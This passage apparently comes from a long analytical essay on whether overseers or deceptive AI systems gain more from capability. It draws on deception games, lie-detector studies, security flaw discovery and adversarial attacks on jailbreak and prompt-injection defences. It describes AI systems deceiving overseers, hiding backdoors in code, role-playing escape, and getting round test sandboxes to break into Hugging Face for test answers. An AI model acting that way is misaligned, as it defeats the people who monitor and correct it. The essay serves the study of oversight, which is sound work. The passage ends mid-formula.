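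In Backdoor Code, the deceiver alters a working program so that it still passes its usual tests but fails on one particular input. The overseer then inspects the program for hidden behaviour. This was the only game in which the deceiver's slope was steeper than the overseer's, which was nearly flat. But the overseers started with an advantage, and even the strongest deceivers won no more than about half their games against the weakest overseers.

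Smarter models wrote more backdoors that worked, but they hid the working ones no better than weaker models did. Even so, an overseer who misses a fixed share of working backdoors will miss more when models write more of them. The backdoors were also simpler than real attacks, which can span many files, and would often have been obvious to people.

Wargames is a role-playing game about an AI company. One model plays an AI that tries to gain trust and escape, another plays the monitor that tries to stop it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash narrates. In each turn, which represents a month, both players list five actions and the narrator decides what happens. After five turns, the narrator decides whether the AI has escaped. Smarter monitors did better, but smarter models playing the AI did about as well as weaker ones, even after the researchers adjusted the rules to try to make intelligence matter.

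The narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may be part of the reason. It was slightly weaker than the best player, and a clever plan works only if the narrator recognises that it is clever. In 12% of the games, it also used the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, as the person the AI was trying to manipulate. The character seems to come from a chatbot site. Engels and colleagues add that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

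General ability helped the overseer more in three games and the deceiver more in one. Mafia is probably the best evidence that it favours the overseer, because the deceiver's performance in the other two may have stayed flat due to the design of those games.

### Chains of overseers

An overseer too weak to oversee a model directly could use a chain of intermediate models. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

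Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a deceiver of equal ability. Suppose also that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's game rating.

| Steps in the chain | Ability gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
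| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Adding steps helps at first because each overseer faces a deceiver closer to its own level. After four steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh this benefit. A chain helps only if the overseer already has an advantage at equal ability. Without that advantage, even a second step would lower the chance of success, from 1.0% to 0.8%.

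Engels and colleagues used the slopes from their four games to estimate how often the best possible chain would succeed against a model 400 points above the first overseer. The estimates were 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The overseer's steeper slopes in Mafia and Wargames were not nearly enough to make up for the 400-point gap, and the chances of success fall further as the gap widens.

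These figures are extrapolations. The strongest model in the study was only 274 points above the weakest, and the calculation assumes the slopes continue in a straight line with no ceiling. It also treats the steps as independent, but a deceptive model that got through one step would become the overseer at the next and might let its successor through. This is close to Ryan Greenblatt's worry about using each generation of AI to control the next.

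The risk also builds up if developers have to repeat the process. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control drops below half after seven attempts. Developers can improve the odds by keeping the gap small, which may mean waiting to build a stronger model until a trusted one is not far behind it.

### Newer models and better measurements

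The models in those four games date from April 2025 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) did include reasoning models, and its results favoured the deceiver. In the video game Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks while impostors secretly kill them, and the survivors meet to vote out suspects. In 2,054 games of a text version, played by 18 models, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 were much better impostors than other models, but not noticeably better crewmates.

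That would be bad for overseers, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But an impostor can win without fooling anyone, by killing efficiently or letting time run out. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured deception separately from winning by asking players, before and after each meeting, how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. An impostor who deceives well should leave the meeting less suspected than before.

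Mirakhor ran more than 8,700 games with models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with how well it identified impostors (0.81), but its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with how well it lowered suspicion (0.22). When models played against copies of themselves, meetings increased suspicion of the impostors on average for every model. Among models with publicly available weights, the larger ones were better at detection but not at deception.

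The reasoning models in the earlier study may therefore have been better at winning than at deceiving. However, Mirakhor's version of the game favours detection. The software checks players' claims about where they were against its own records and alerts the listeners when it finds a lie. It also gives impostors three ready-made lies to choose from, so a clever model has less room to invent a better one. These crewmates are in a similar position to an overseer who has reliable logs of what an AI system did, rather than one who has only the system's own account.

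General ability does not always predict skill at detection either. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) ran 14,000 games of a small version of Mafia in which a detective who knows who the mafioso is has to convince a villager. Grok 3 Mini, a small, cheap model, voted correctly as the villager 85.7% of the time. The more advanced Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

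Costa and Vicente found that a simple formula predicts the mafioso's chance of winning, p, fairly well:

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds of winning, m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is the villager's skill at detection. If the detective is more convincing than the mafioso, a higher v helps the villager. But if the mafioso is more convincing by one point, raising v from 1 to 2 increases the mafioso's chance of winning from 73% to 88%. So v measures how strongly the villager responds to the more convincing case. A smarter judge of arguments helps the overseer only if someone makes the honest argument well.

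Outside games, the evidence is also mixed. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested Qwen models of four sizes as judges of deceptive agents, in all 16 combinations of judge and agent. The judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and reasoning. Smaller judges did worse than larger ones, and having the judge reason first did not reliably help. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, smarter models were no better at hiding their work.

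A wider capability gap can instead favour the detector, depending on the method. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction, which scores a model's answers by how much they help to predict other models' answers. The method became more resistant to deception as the gap widened, and weak models could identify a more advanced one that had learned during ordinary training to mislead people.

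Other recent tests measure how often models deceive rather than how well. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which one agent knows more than the others, the rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. *DecepEval* (2026) put models under pressure to deceive and found that more capable models generally deceived less when using tools, but perhaps slightly more when writing code. A model's willingness to deceive therefore doesn't simply rise or fall with its ability.

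A weakness of most of these experiments is that the researchers gave the models a reason to deceive, either by telling them to or through the rules of a game. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models of very different sizes. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. But when they trained models to hide something, the accuracy of three of the detectors fell from 81–85% to 50–65%, where 50% is chance.

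The fourth detector, a language model that read the other models' reasoning, still scored 82%. It had an advantage because the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that their detector caught prompted lies almost perfectly but did little better than chance on lies the models told unprompted. Games that assign the role of deceiver may therefore make detection look easier than it would be against a model that learned to deceive by itself.

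### When the overseer loses its help

In these games, a defeat doesn't weaken the overseer in the next round. In real life it might, because overseers increasingly need AI systems to help them build better monitors. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has modelled this danger mathematically. Its model divides the AI work that goes into building future AI into cooperative work, which supports oversight, and uncooperative work, which undermines it. Each kind of work tends to produce more AI of the same kind.

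Uncooperative work starts at 5% of the total. It grows by reproducing itself and through leakage, which is when people or cooperative AI systems produce uncooperative AI by accident. Monitoring and repairs hold it back. The share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers is

O = m / (m + e)

where m is the stock of monitoring methods and e is the stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape notice. People and cooperative AI add to m. Uncooperative AI adds to e, as does the growing complexity of AI systems. EleutherAI estimates that monitoring covers about half of all misbehaviour today and that developers have fixed a little over half of what it covers, so they stop about 28% of the total.

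If the uncooperative share grows, less work goes into monitoring and more into evading it. Coverage then falls, so more uncooperative work survives and the overseer has even less help catching up. Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share passes 10%, which the group somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk, about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much as people do to AI development. It eventually settles at about 25%.

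The contest between monitoring and evasion explains only part of this. Even if monitoring coverage stayed at one half for ever, leakage and self-reproduction would take the uncooperative share past 10%, to about 16% in EleutherAI's equations.

EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative AI is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative AI is at monitoring, but admits that it has no strong reason to choose two rather than ten. Its main argument for giving evasion the advantage is about effort rather than intelligence. An uncooperative system will probably try harder because getting caught could be the end of it, whereas a cooperative system loses much less by missing a single case.

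The overseer could make up for this by roughly tripling its investment in monitoring or by fixing known problems about six times as fast. Either would keep the uncooperative share below 10%. But even extremely fast repairs could not get the share below about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not found.

The outcome is very uncertain. When EleutherAI varied its assumptions, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures. If, when AI's contribution matched people's, observed misbehaviour was no higher than it is today, that figure rose to 60%, and it fell to 29% if misbehaviour was higher. But every good future had a bad one with almost the same observed misbehaviour, so a good record could not prove that the overseer was winning.

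The central estimate may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that all of today's misbehaviour reproduces itself in later models. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. But uncooperative AI might sometimes find an unusually effective way to spread. When EleutherAI added large swings of this kind to the model, the share of good futures fell from 35% to as little as 20%. The model also assumes that developers never respond to rising misbehaviour by slowing down or spending more on oversight.

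## Whether flaws run out, on the evidence of computer security

Spending more on oversight is most worthwhile if the overseer can be fooled in only a limited number of ways. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of computer attacks, the number of flaws is fixed, so a defender who keeps searching eventually finds them all. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether real software is like this, and AI has recently given them much more evidence.

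### Whether defenders find the attackers' flaws

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if some attacker knows about the flaw or would have found it. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), doubted that attackers often would. Publishing a fix also has a cost, because it tells every attacker about the flaw while many users have yet to install the fix. Let C_pub be the cost of the break-ins that follow publication, C_priv the cost of earlier break-ins by an attacker who found the flaw in secret, and p the chance that an attacker will find the flaw if the researcher keeps quiet. Publishing lowers the expected cost only if

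p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the break-ins after publication cost 100 and the secret ones cost 25, publishing is worthwhile only when p is above 100/125, or 80%.

To estimate p, Rescorla examined 1,391 flaws from a public database. If people were using up the supply of flaws, each version of a program should have yielded fewer new ones as it aged, but he found no clear decline. Even an estimate that he thought exaggerated the depletion implied that it took about two and a half years to use up half the flaws, and he could not rule out that there was no depletion at all. With so many flaws left, two people searching at random would rarely find the same one.

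The weak point of this analysis is that nobody had recorded how hard people were searching. If the supply of flaws was shrinking while the number of searchers grew, the rate of discovery could still have held steady. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) has the same problem but uses more accurate dates, taken from the change records of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers deliberately search for flaws. People found 39 flaws in version 2.2 over thirty months. Two of the ten statistical models Ozment tried fitted the data, giving estimates of about 4 and about 11 remaining flaws. A later study with more data also found a decline in the rate of discovery, but it began later and was slower. So flaws in a carefully maintained program may run low, but this takes years.

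Ozment also looked for flaws that more than one person had found independently. Between 2002 and 2004, Microsoft credited outsiders with reporting 182 flaws, and at least two people had independently reported 14 of them, or 7.7%. That figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put the rate at 12.7% overall and 21.9% for Android.

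A RAND study seemed to suggest the opposite, because the exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in its collection had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. But as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, RAND measured how often secret flaws become public, not how often a second attacker secretly finds them.

If defenders found attackers' flaws at the rate that Herr and colleagues report, an attacker with 100 secret flaws would lose only about 13 of them. This is a rough guide at best, because the flaws attackers keep secret may differ from the ones people report. The figures also date from a time when people did most of the searching. One of Ozment's explanations for rediscovery was that people use similar tools, and AI could give both sides much the same tool.

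### What AI has changed

The US defence research agency DARPA planted flaws in real software for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. The competing AI systems found 77% of them and patched 61%. Because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, they could tell what share the systems missed. Nobody can do this for ordinary software. But planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that have survived years of use.

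In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a month later that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. A few months earlier, the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

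Optimists think these numbers mark a move from sparse to dense searching. When people searched by hand, each side examined a small part of the code, and the two sides rarely found the same flaws. If defenders find 90% of the flaws instead of 5%, an attacker who searches independently can use only 10% of the flaws they find, instead of 95%. Companies can also search new code before they release it, so fewer flaws reach users.

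The Firefox figures could mean that Mythos Preview found most of the remaining flaws or, less comfortably, that each stronger model will keep finding flaws the last one missed. One way to tell would be to run a newer model on code that Mythos Preview has already searched and see how many flaws it finds.

Defenders also have to fix what they find. Anthropic has been searching for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, and publishes a running count of the flaws it reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November.

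| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported | Known to have a patch | Share with a patch | Without a known patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Some of the reports were too recent for anyone to have acted on them, and Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch. The two counts are also not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic removed duplicate reports from the November total, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

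Most of the delay comes from human work, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a report and design a fix. By November, Claude had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Repairs go faster when a company owns the code. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This supports Slayton's view that much of the attackers' success comes from how defenders organise themselves.

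Other security experts doubt some of Anthropic's figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic gave the number of patched flaws as 421 in one place and 202 in another. The maintainer of curl, a popular tool for transferring data, examined five flaws that Mythos Preview had reported and confirmed one. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that the company has released too little detail for outsiders to check its claims. The exact totals may therefore be wrong, but in all of these accounts AI is finding flaws much faster than people are fixing them.

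Once a patch is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the patch fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Many household devices and industrial machines rarely get updates at all. AI makes delays in updating more dangerous by shortening the time it takes to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic expects software to eventually become far more secure, but expects new risks in the meantime.

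AI also weakens Rescorla's argument for leaving flaws alone. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier post by his company, VulnCheck, describes a flaw in OpenSSL encryption software that another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. If attackers soon have models as good as Mythos Preview, they will probably find many of the same flaws. The chance of rediscovery, p, could then be high enough to make publishing a fix the better choice.

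### When both sides have AI

Counting flaws doesn't show who wins when AI attacks and defends at the same time. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 contests of 15 minutes each between pairs of teams on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team had one AI agent to attack the opponent's computer and another to defend its own, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.

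The defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attackers broke in only 28.3% of the time. But patching a flaw can break the service the computer provides. Defenders patched a flaw and kept the service fully available in 23.9% of cases, and in 15.2% they also kept every intruder out. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

With only 46 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it is weak evidence that the two sides are equal. The defenders also started with full control of their own computers, while the attackers had only an address. Some of the researchers work for the company that develops the agent software. Still, the results of the contests depend heavily on what counts as a successful defence. An overseer could prevent a lot of deception by stopping a model from doing anything useful, but few developers would accept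 that.

Lohn doubts that the wider question has a single answer. He collected nine arguments for each side, and several have a near counterpart on the other. An attacker needs to succeed only once, but has to get through every layer of defence to do so. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design the network and can watch what happens on it. Defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their services reliable, but attacks take time and risk escalation. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. He thinks it is more useful to look for ways to shift the balance towards defence than to decide which side it favours.

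An AI developer has the defenders' main advantages, but it has to use them. It builds the environment a model works in and can record what the model does there. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 several of the company's models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet during tests of their hacking ability. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the tests.

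Hugging Face caught the intrusion with AI of its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, describes a monitoring system in which a language model sorts real warning signs from everyday noise. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers.

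OpenAI was slower, and its security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. One of its teams had seen agents using forbidden channels and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how much this mattered. The models had often described openly in their reasoning what they were doing, so the delay had more to do with how OpenAI used its evidence than with any skill the models had at hiding it.

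OpenAI also found causes that it could have removed in advance. Training had reinforced attempts to probe hidden files and system settings, which became more common during a run that contributed to the main model involved. The agents were also reluctant to give up on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

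### Defences that work by design

A defender who cannot find every flaw can sometimes choose a design that makes attacks impractical. For example, a website can store a hash of each password, which is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what the user types and compares it with the stored hash. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess passwords and hash every guess.

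If the site chooses a calculation that takes a tenth of a second, users will hardly notice the delay, but a billion guesses will take the thief's processor about three years. The site can also mix a different random value into each password, which forces the thief to start again for every user. Neither measure protects someone whose password is among the 10,000 most common, because the thief can try all of those in less than 20 minutes.

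Encryption keys can give the defender a much larger advantage when the attacker has no better method than guessing. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys but adds very little to the computation needed to use one. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 64-bit key would take about seven months. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^19 years, far longer than the age of the universe.

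Programmers can also get rid of whole classes of flaws by changing the language they write in. In older languages such as C, a program can write data past the end of the space reserved for it, or keep using memory it has already released, and attackers can exploit both mistakes. Memory-safe languages prevent or catch most of these errors. Memory errors account for about two-thirds of the flaws that Anthropic lists with an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. However, one of those listed was in Firecracker, which is written in Rust, a memory-safe language that lets programmers switch off some of its checks.

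Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee because it shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, yet the proof took them about 20 person-years. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the hardware works as described, and it doesn't cover behaviour that the specification leaves out.

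Good mathematics also doesn't protect a system if the software that uses it has a mistake. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use and that Anthropic notes is known for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, without guessing a key of any length.

Sometimes the mathematics itself offers less protection than the key length suggests. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit number from the public RSA challenge.

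Each extra bit in an RSA key helps the defender less than it would if guessing were the best attack, because much better attacks exist. By the usual estimate, adding 195 bits to an 829-bit number, to make it 1,024 bits long, makes it only about 200 times harder to factor. But a 2,048-bit number, a common minimum today, is hundreds of billions of times harder to factor than an 829-bit one. Defenders can therefore stay well ahead of gradual progress in factoring if they replace their old keys.

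A new mathematical idea could do more damage. Suppose somebody found an attack that cut an encryption system's effective key strength from 128 bits to 64. The search in the earlier example would then take seven months instead of 10^19 years. If researchers found the attack before anyone used the system, its designers could withdraw the system. But an attacker who found it years later and kept it secret could read messages that everyone else believed were safe.

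### What carries over to oversight

Overseers can borrow some of these designs. For example, they can remove a coding agent's permission to edit its tests, but this works only if the agent cannot find a flaw in the software that enforces the rule. OpenAI's models did find such flaws, so restrictions on an AI system still depend on ordinary computer security.

Hashes can protect records as well as passwords. Anthropic publishes a hash of the details of each software flaw before revealing them, so that anyone can later check that they haven't changed. A developer could also hash the logs of a model's actions and store the hashes where the model cannot reach them. The model could not then rewrite the logs without leaving evidence, but this would not help if the logs were false to begin with.

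Formal proof is much harder to apply to AI oversight, because it requires an exact specification. An operating system's specification can state exactly which programs may read which parts of memory, but nobody knows how to write a similarly exact one for a language model that never misleads its overseer.

The overseer's biggest disadvantage is confirming a suspicion. A researcher who thinks a program has a flaw can build a working demonstration, such as an input that makes the program crash. The security firms that work with Anthropic try to reproduce each flaw they review, and they have confirmed 94% as real. An overseer can sometimes do something similar, such as rerunning the tests when a coding agent reports that they all pass. But if a detector suggests that a model has a hidden goal, or is deliberately doing badly on a test, there is often no equivalent check. The model may offer an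 innocent explanation, and the overseer may have no way to show that it is false.

This makes false alarms a much bigger problem. In the earlier example of a company that monitors 10,000 sessions, only about one alarm in twelve was real. Reviewers would quickly dismiss the other eleven if they could check each alarm by trying to reproduce the problem, but without that check they might have to treat all twelve as possible deceptions, or start ignoring them.

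A demonstration is also useful after the repair, because an engineer can run the same attack on the patched program and check that the attack now fails. An overseer who has trained a model to stop lying can ask it the same question again, but a truthful answer might mean that the model has become more honest or only that it has learned which lies get caught.

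## Whether defences survive an attacker who adapts, on the evidence of adversarial machine learning

Researchers who protect image classifiers from adversarial examples have long faced a similar problem. When a retrained classifier resists an attack that used to fool it, it may have become robust in general or only learned to resist that one attack. To find out which, researchers can test it against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs a new attack against it. For more than ten years, adaptive attackers have usually broken the defences they targeted.

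### Training against the worst case

Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), wrote the contest as one choice inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The attacker searches S, the set of allowed changes, for the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible when added to x. The defender then searches for the weights θ that make the average (E) of this worst-case loss as small as possible.

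Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. A photograph of a panda scores 0.8. If an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.01, the worst change lowers the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.2, and the classifier gets the photograph wrong. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.01, so a defender who tested the classifier with random noise would find nothing wrong with it.

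In adversarial training, the defender alters inputs to fool the current model, trains the model on them with their correct labels, and repeats the process. Nobody can calculate the worst alteration for a large neural network, so the defender has to search for a damaging one. If the search is weak, training may make that search fail while leaving the model vulnerable to a better one.

Madry and colleagues used a strong search, and their results held up. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their classifier labelled about 87% of ordinary photographs and about 46% of attacked ones correctly. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had raised accuracy on attacked photographs to about 74%. That is real progress, but it took years of work on small photographs, against an attacker who could make only faint changes.

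### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Most other defences did much worse. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven made damaging changes harder for an attacker's search to find but did not eliminate them. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly. The method of Madry and colleagues was one of the two that did not depend on obstructing the search.

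By 2020, researchers widely accepted that they should test defences against adaptive attacks, and many tried to. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 published defences they examined, most of which had come with such tests. They had chosen the 13 as teaching examples, so the result isn't an estimate of how many defences fail, but it does suggest that people are poor at attacking their own work.

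The same thing has since happened with defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

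| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
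| MELON | Runs the model a second time on a decoy task and compares its actions | 95% |

Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list of older ones, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Those figures were accurate, but only for an attacker who does not adapt.

The detector results are the most worrying for an overseer. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector could have caught them only by also flagging a lot of harmless text. Adding more detectors did not stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they block careless attackers.

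People were better attackers than the automated methods. More than 500 took part in an online competition. On a subset of the tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A company that tests its safeguards only with software could therefore miss attacks that people would find.

The study leaves out the resources each attack required. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, rather than how hard it was to break. But the offence-defence balance depends on how hard defences are to break. A defence that always fails eventually may still be useful if breaking it takes more resources than the attacker's gain would justify.

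### What each side gets for its computing power

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the cost to both sides. They used ten Pythia models, a family that researchers favour because it comes in many sizes, from about 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers by training each on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks:

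- telling spam from ordinary email
- telling positive film reviews from negative ones
- picking the more helpful of two conversations
- picking the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- checking which of two words is longer

A seventh test measured whether Qwen models that write answers would refuse harmful requests.

The attacker added a short string of text to the end of each message, searching for one that changed the classifier's answer. Howe and colleagues counted only messages the classifier had got right before the attack, so they did not mistake its ordinary errors for successful attacks.

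Before any adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. On every task, the attacker's success rose steadily with more computing power.

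Adversarial training helped much more than size did. In each round, the researchers made 200 new attacks on the current version of the model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary messages. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, usually without making them worse at ordinary messages. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level, although each round took more compute.

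Howe and colleagues then asked how much computing power the attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how quickly this rises as the defender does more adversarial training. Their results roughly fit a curve of the form

A = k × D^s

where A is the attacker's computing power, D is the defender's, and k and s are constants for a given model. If s were 1, doubling the defence would force the attacker to double the attack. For every model size they studied, s was below 1, so when both sides doubled their spending, the attacker gained. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would make the attack only ten times as expensive.

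Moving to a larger model shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more resources than defending it. This is an extrapolation, since none of the models in the study was large enough for defence to have the advantage. The predicted pattern resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea that growing investment helps the attacker first and the defender later, except that here the defender has to invest in larger models as well as in more training.

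Gleave (2024), who worked on the study, was more pessimistic when he presented early results in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*. He described the balance as very favourable to offence and little changed by model size, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more worth exploiting. He added that the defender had to spend orders of magnitude more than the attacker. However, the defender trains the model only once, while the attackers in these experiments had to search again for every message. An attacker who finds one string that works on every message does not have to repeat the search.

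Part of larger models' advantage against attackers may not carry over to oversight. A larger model costs more to attack partly because it costs more to run, and the attacker has to run it many times. But when a developer trains a model against a detector, the developer pays to run the detector on each of the model's attempts, so the developer, rather than the deceptive model, would bear the added cost of a larger detector.

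Defenders also cannot know in advance which attack they will face, so Howe and colleagues tested models on attacks they had not been trained against. Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one. When the attacker moved the added text from the end of the message to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. But no model reliably resisted the attack when the text was at the start, a change that a person would hardly consider new. The researchers ran this last test only once for each model because it was expensive, so the exact numbers could change.

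### A superhuman player that loses to a weak one

The board game Go offers a counterexample to Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the chess program Stockfish, which implies that the stronger player wins. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to download, plays better than any person when it has enough time to search ahead. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it.

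Programs trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and more than 97% when it searched enough to be superhuman. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even amateurs could beat these programs, which won against KataGo by exploiting positions that it badly misjudges.

The same programs also beat other superhuman Go programs they had never played before, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo. Human experts learned to use the strategy too. Adversarial training did not remove the weakness from KataGo, which is discouraging for defenders because Go should be an easy case. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, and programs learn it by playing against opponents that are trying to beat them.

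So a large advantage in general ability does not guarantee victory. This helps both sides of the argument about oversight, because a weak deceiver might find a blind spot in a much stronger monitor, and a weak overseer might find a situation in which a much stronger model reveals its deception. Belrose, who argues that developers can easily control AI, took part in the Go study.

The weaker side in Go could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo as many times as needed, and KataGo did not learn from its defeats during those games. MIRI's premise that the more intelligent side adapts faster has little bearing on a contest in which only one side is adapting.

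### A proof that no small change will work

All of these defences can be trusted only as far as they have been tested against attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The method makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer.

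The noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the input smaller than R can then alter the result, where

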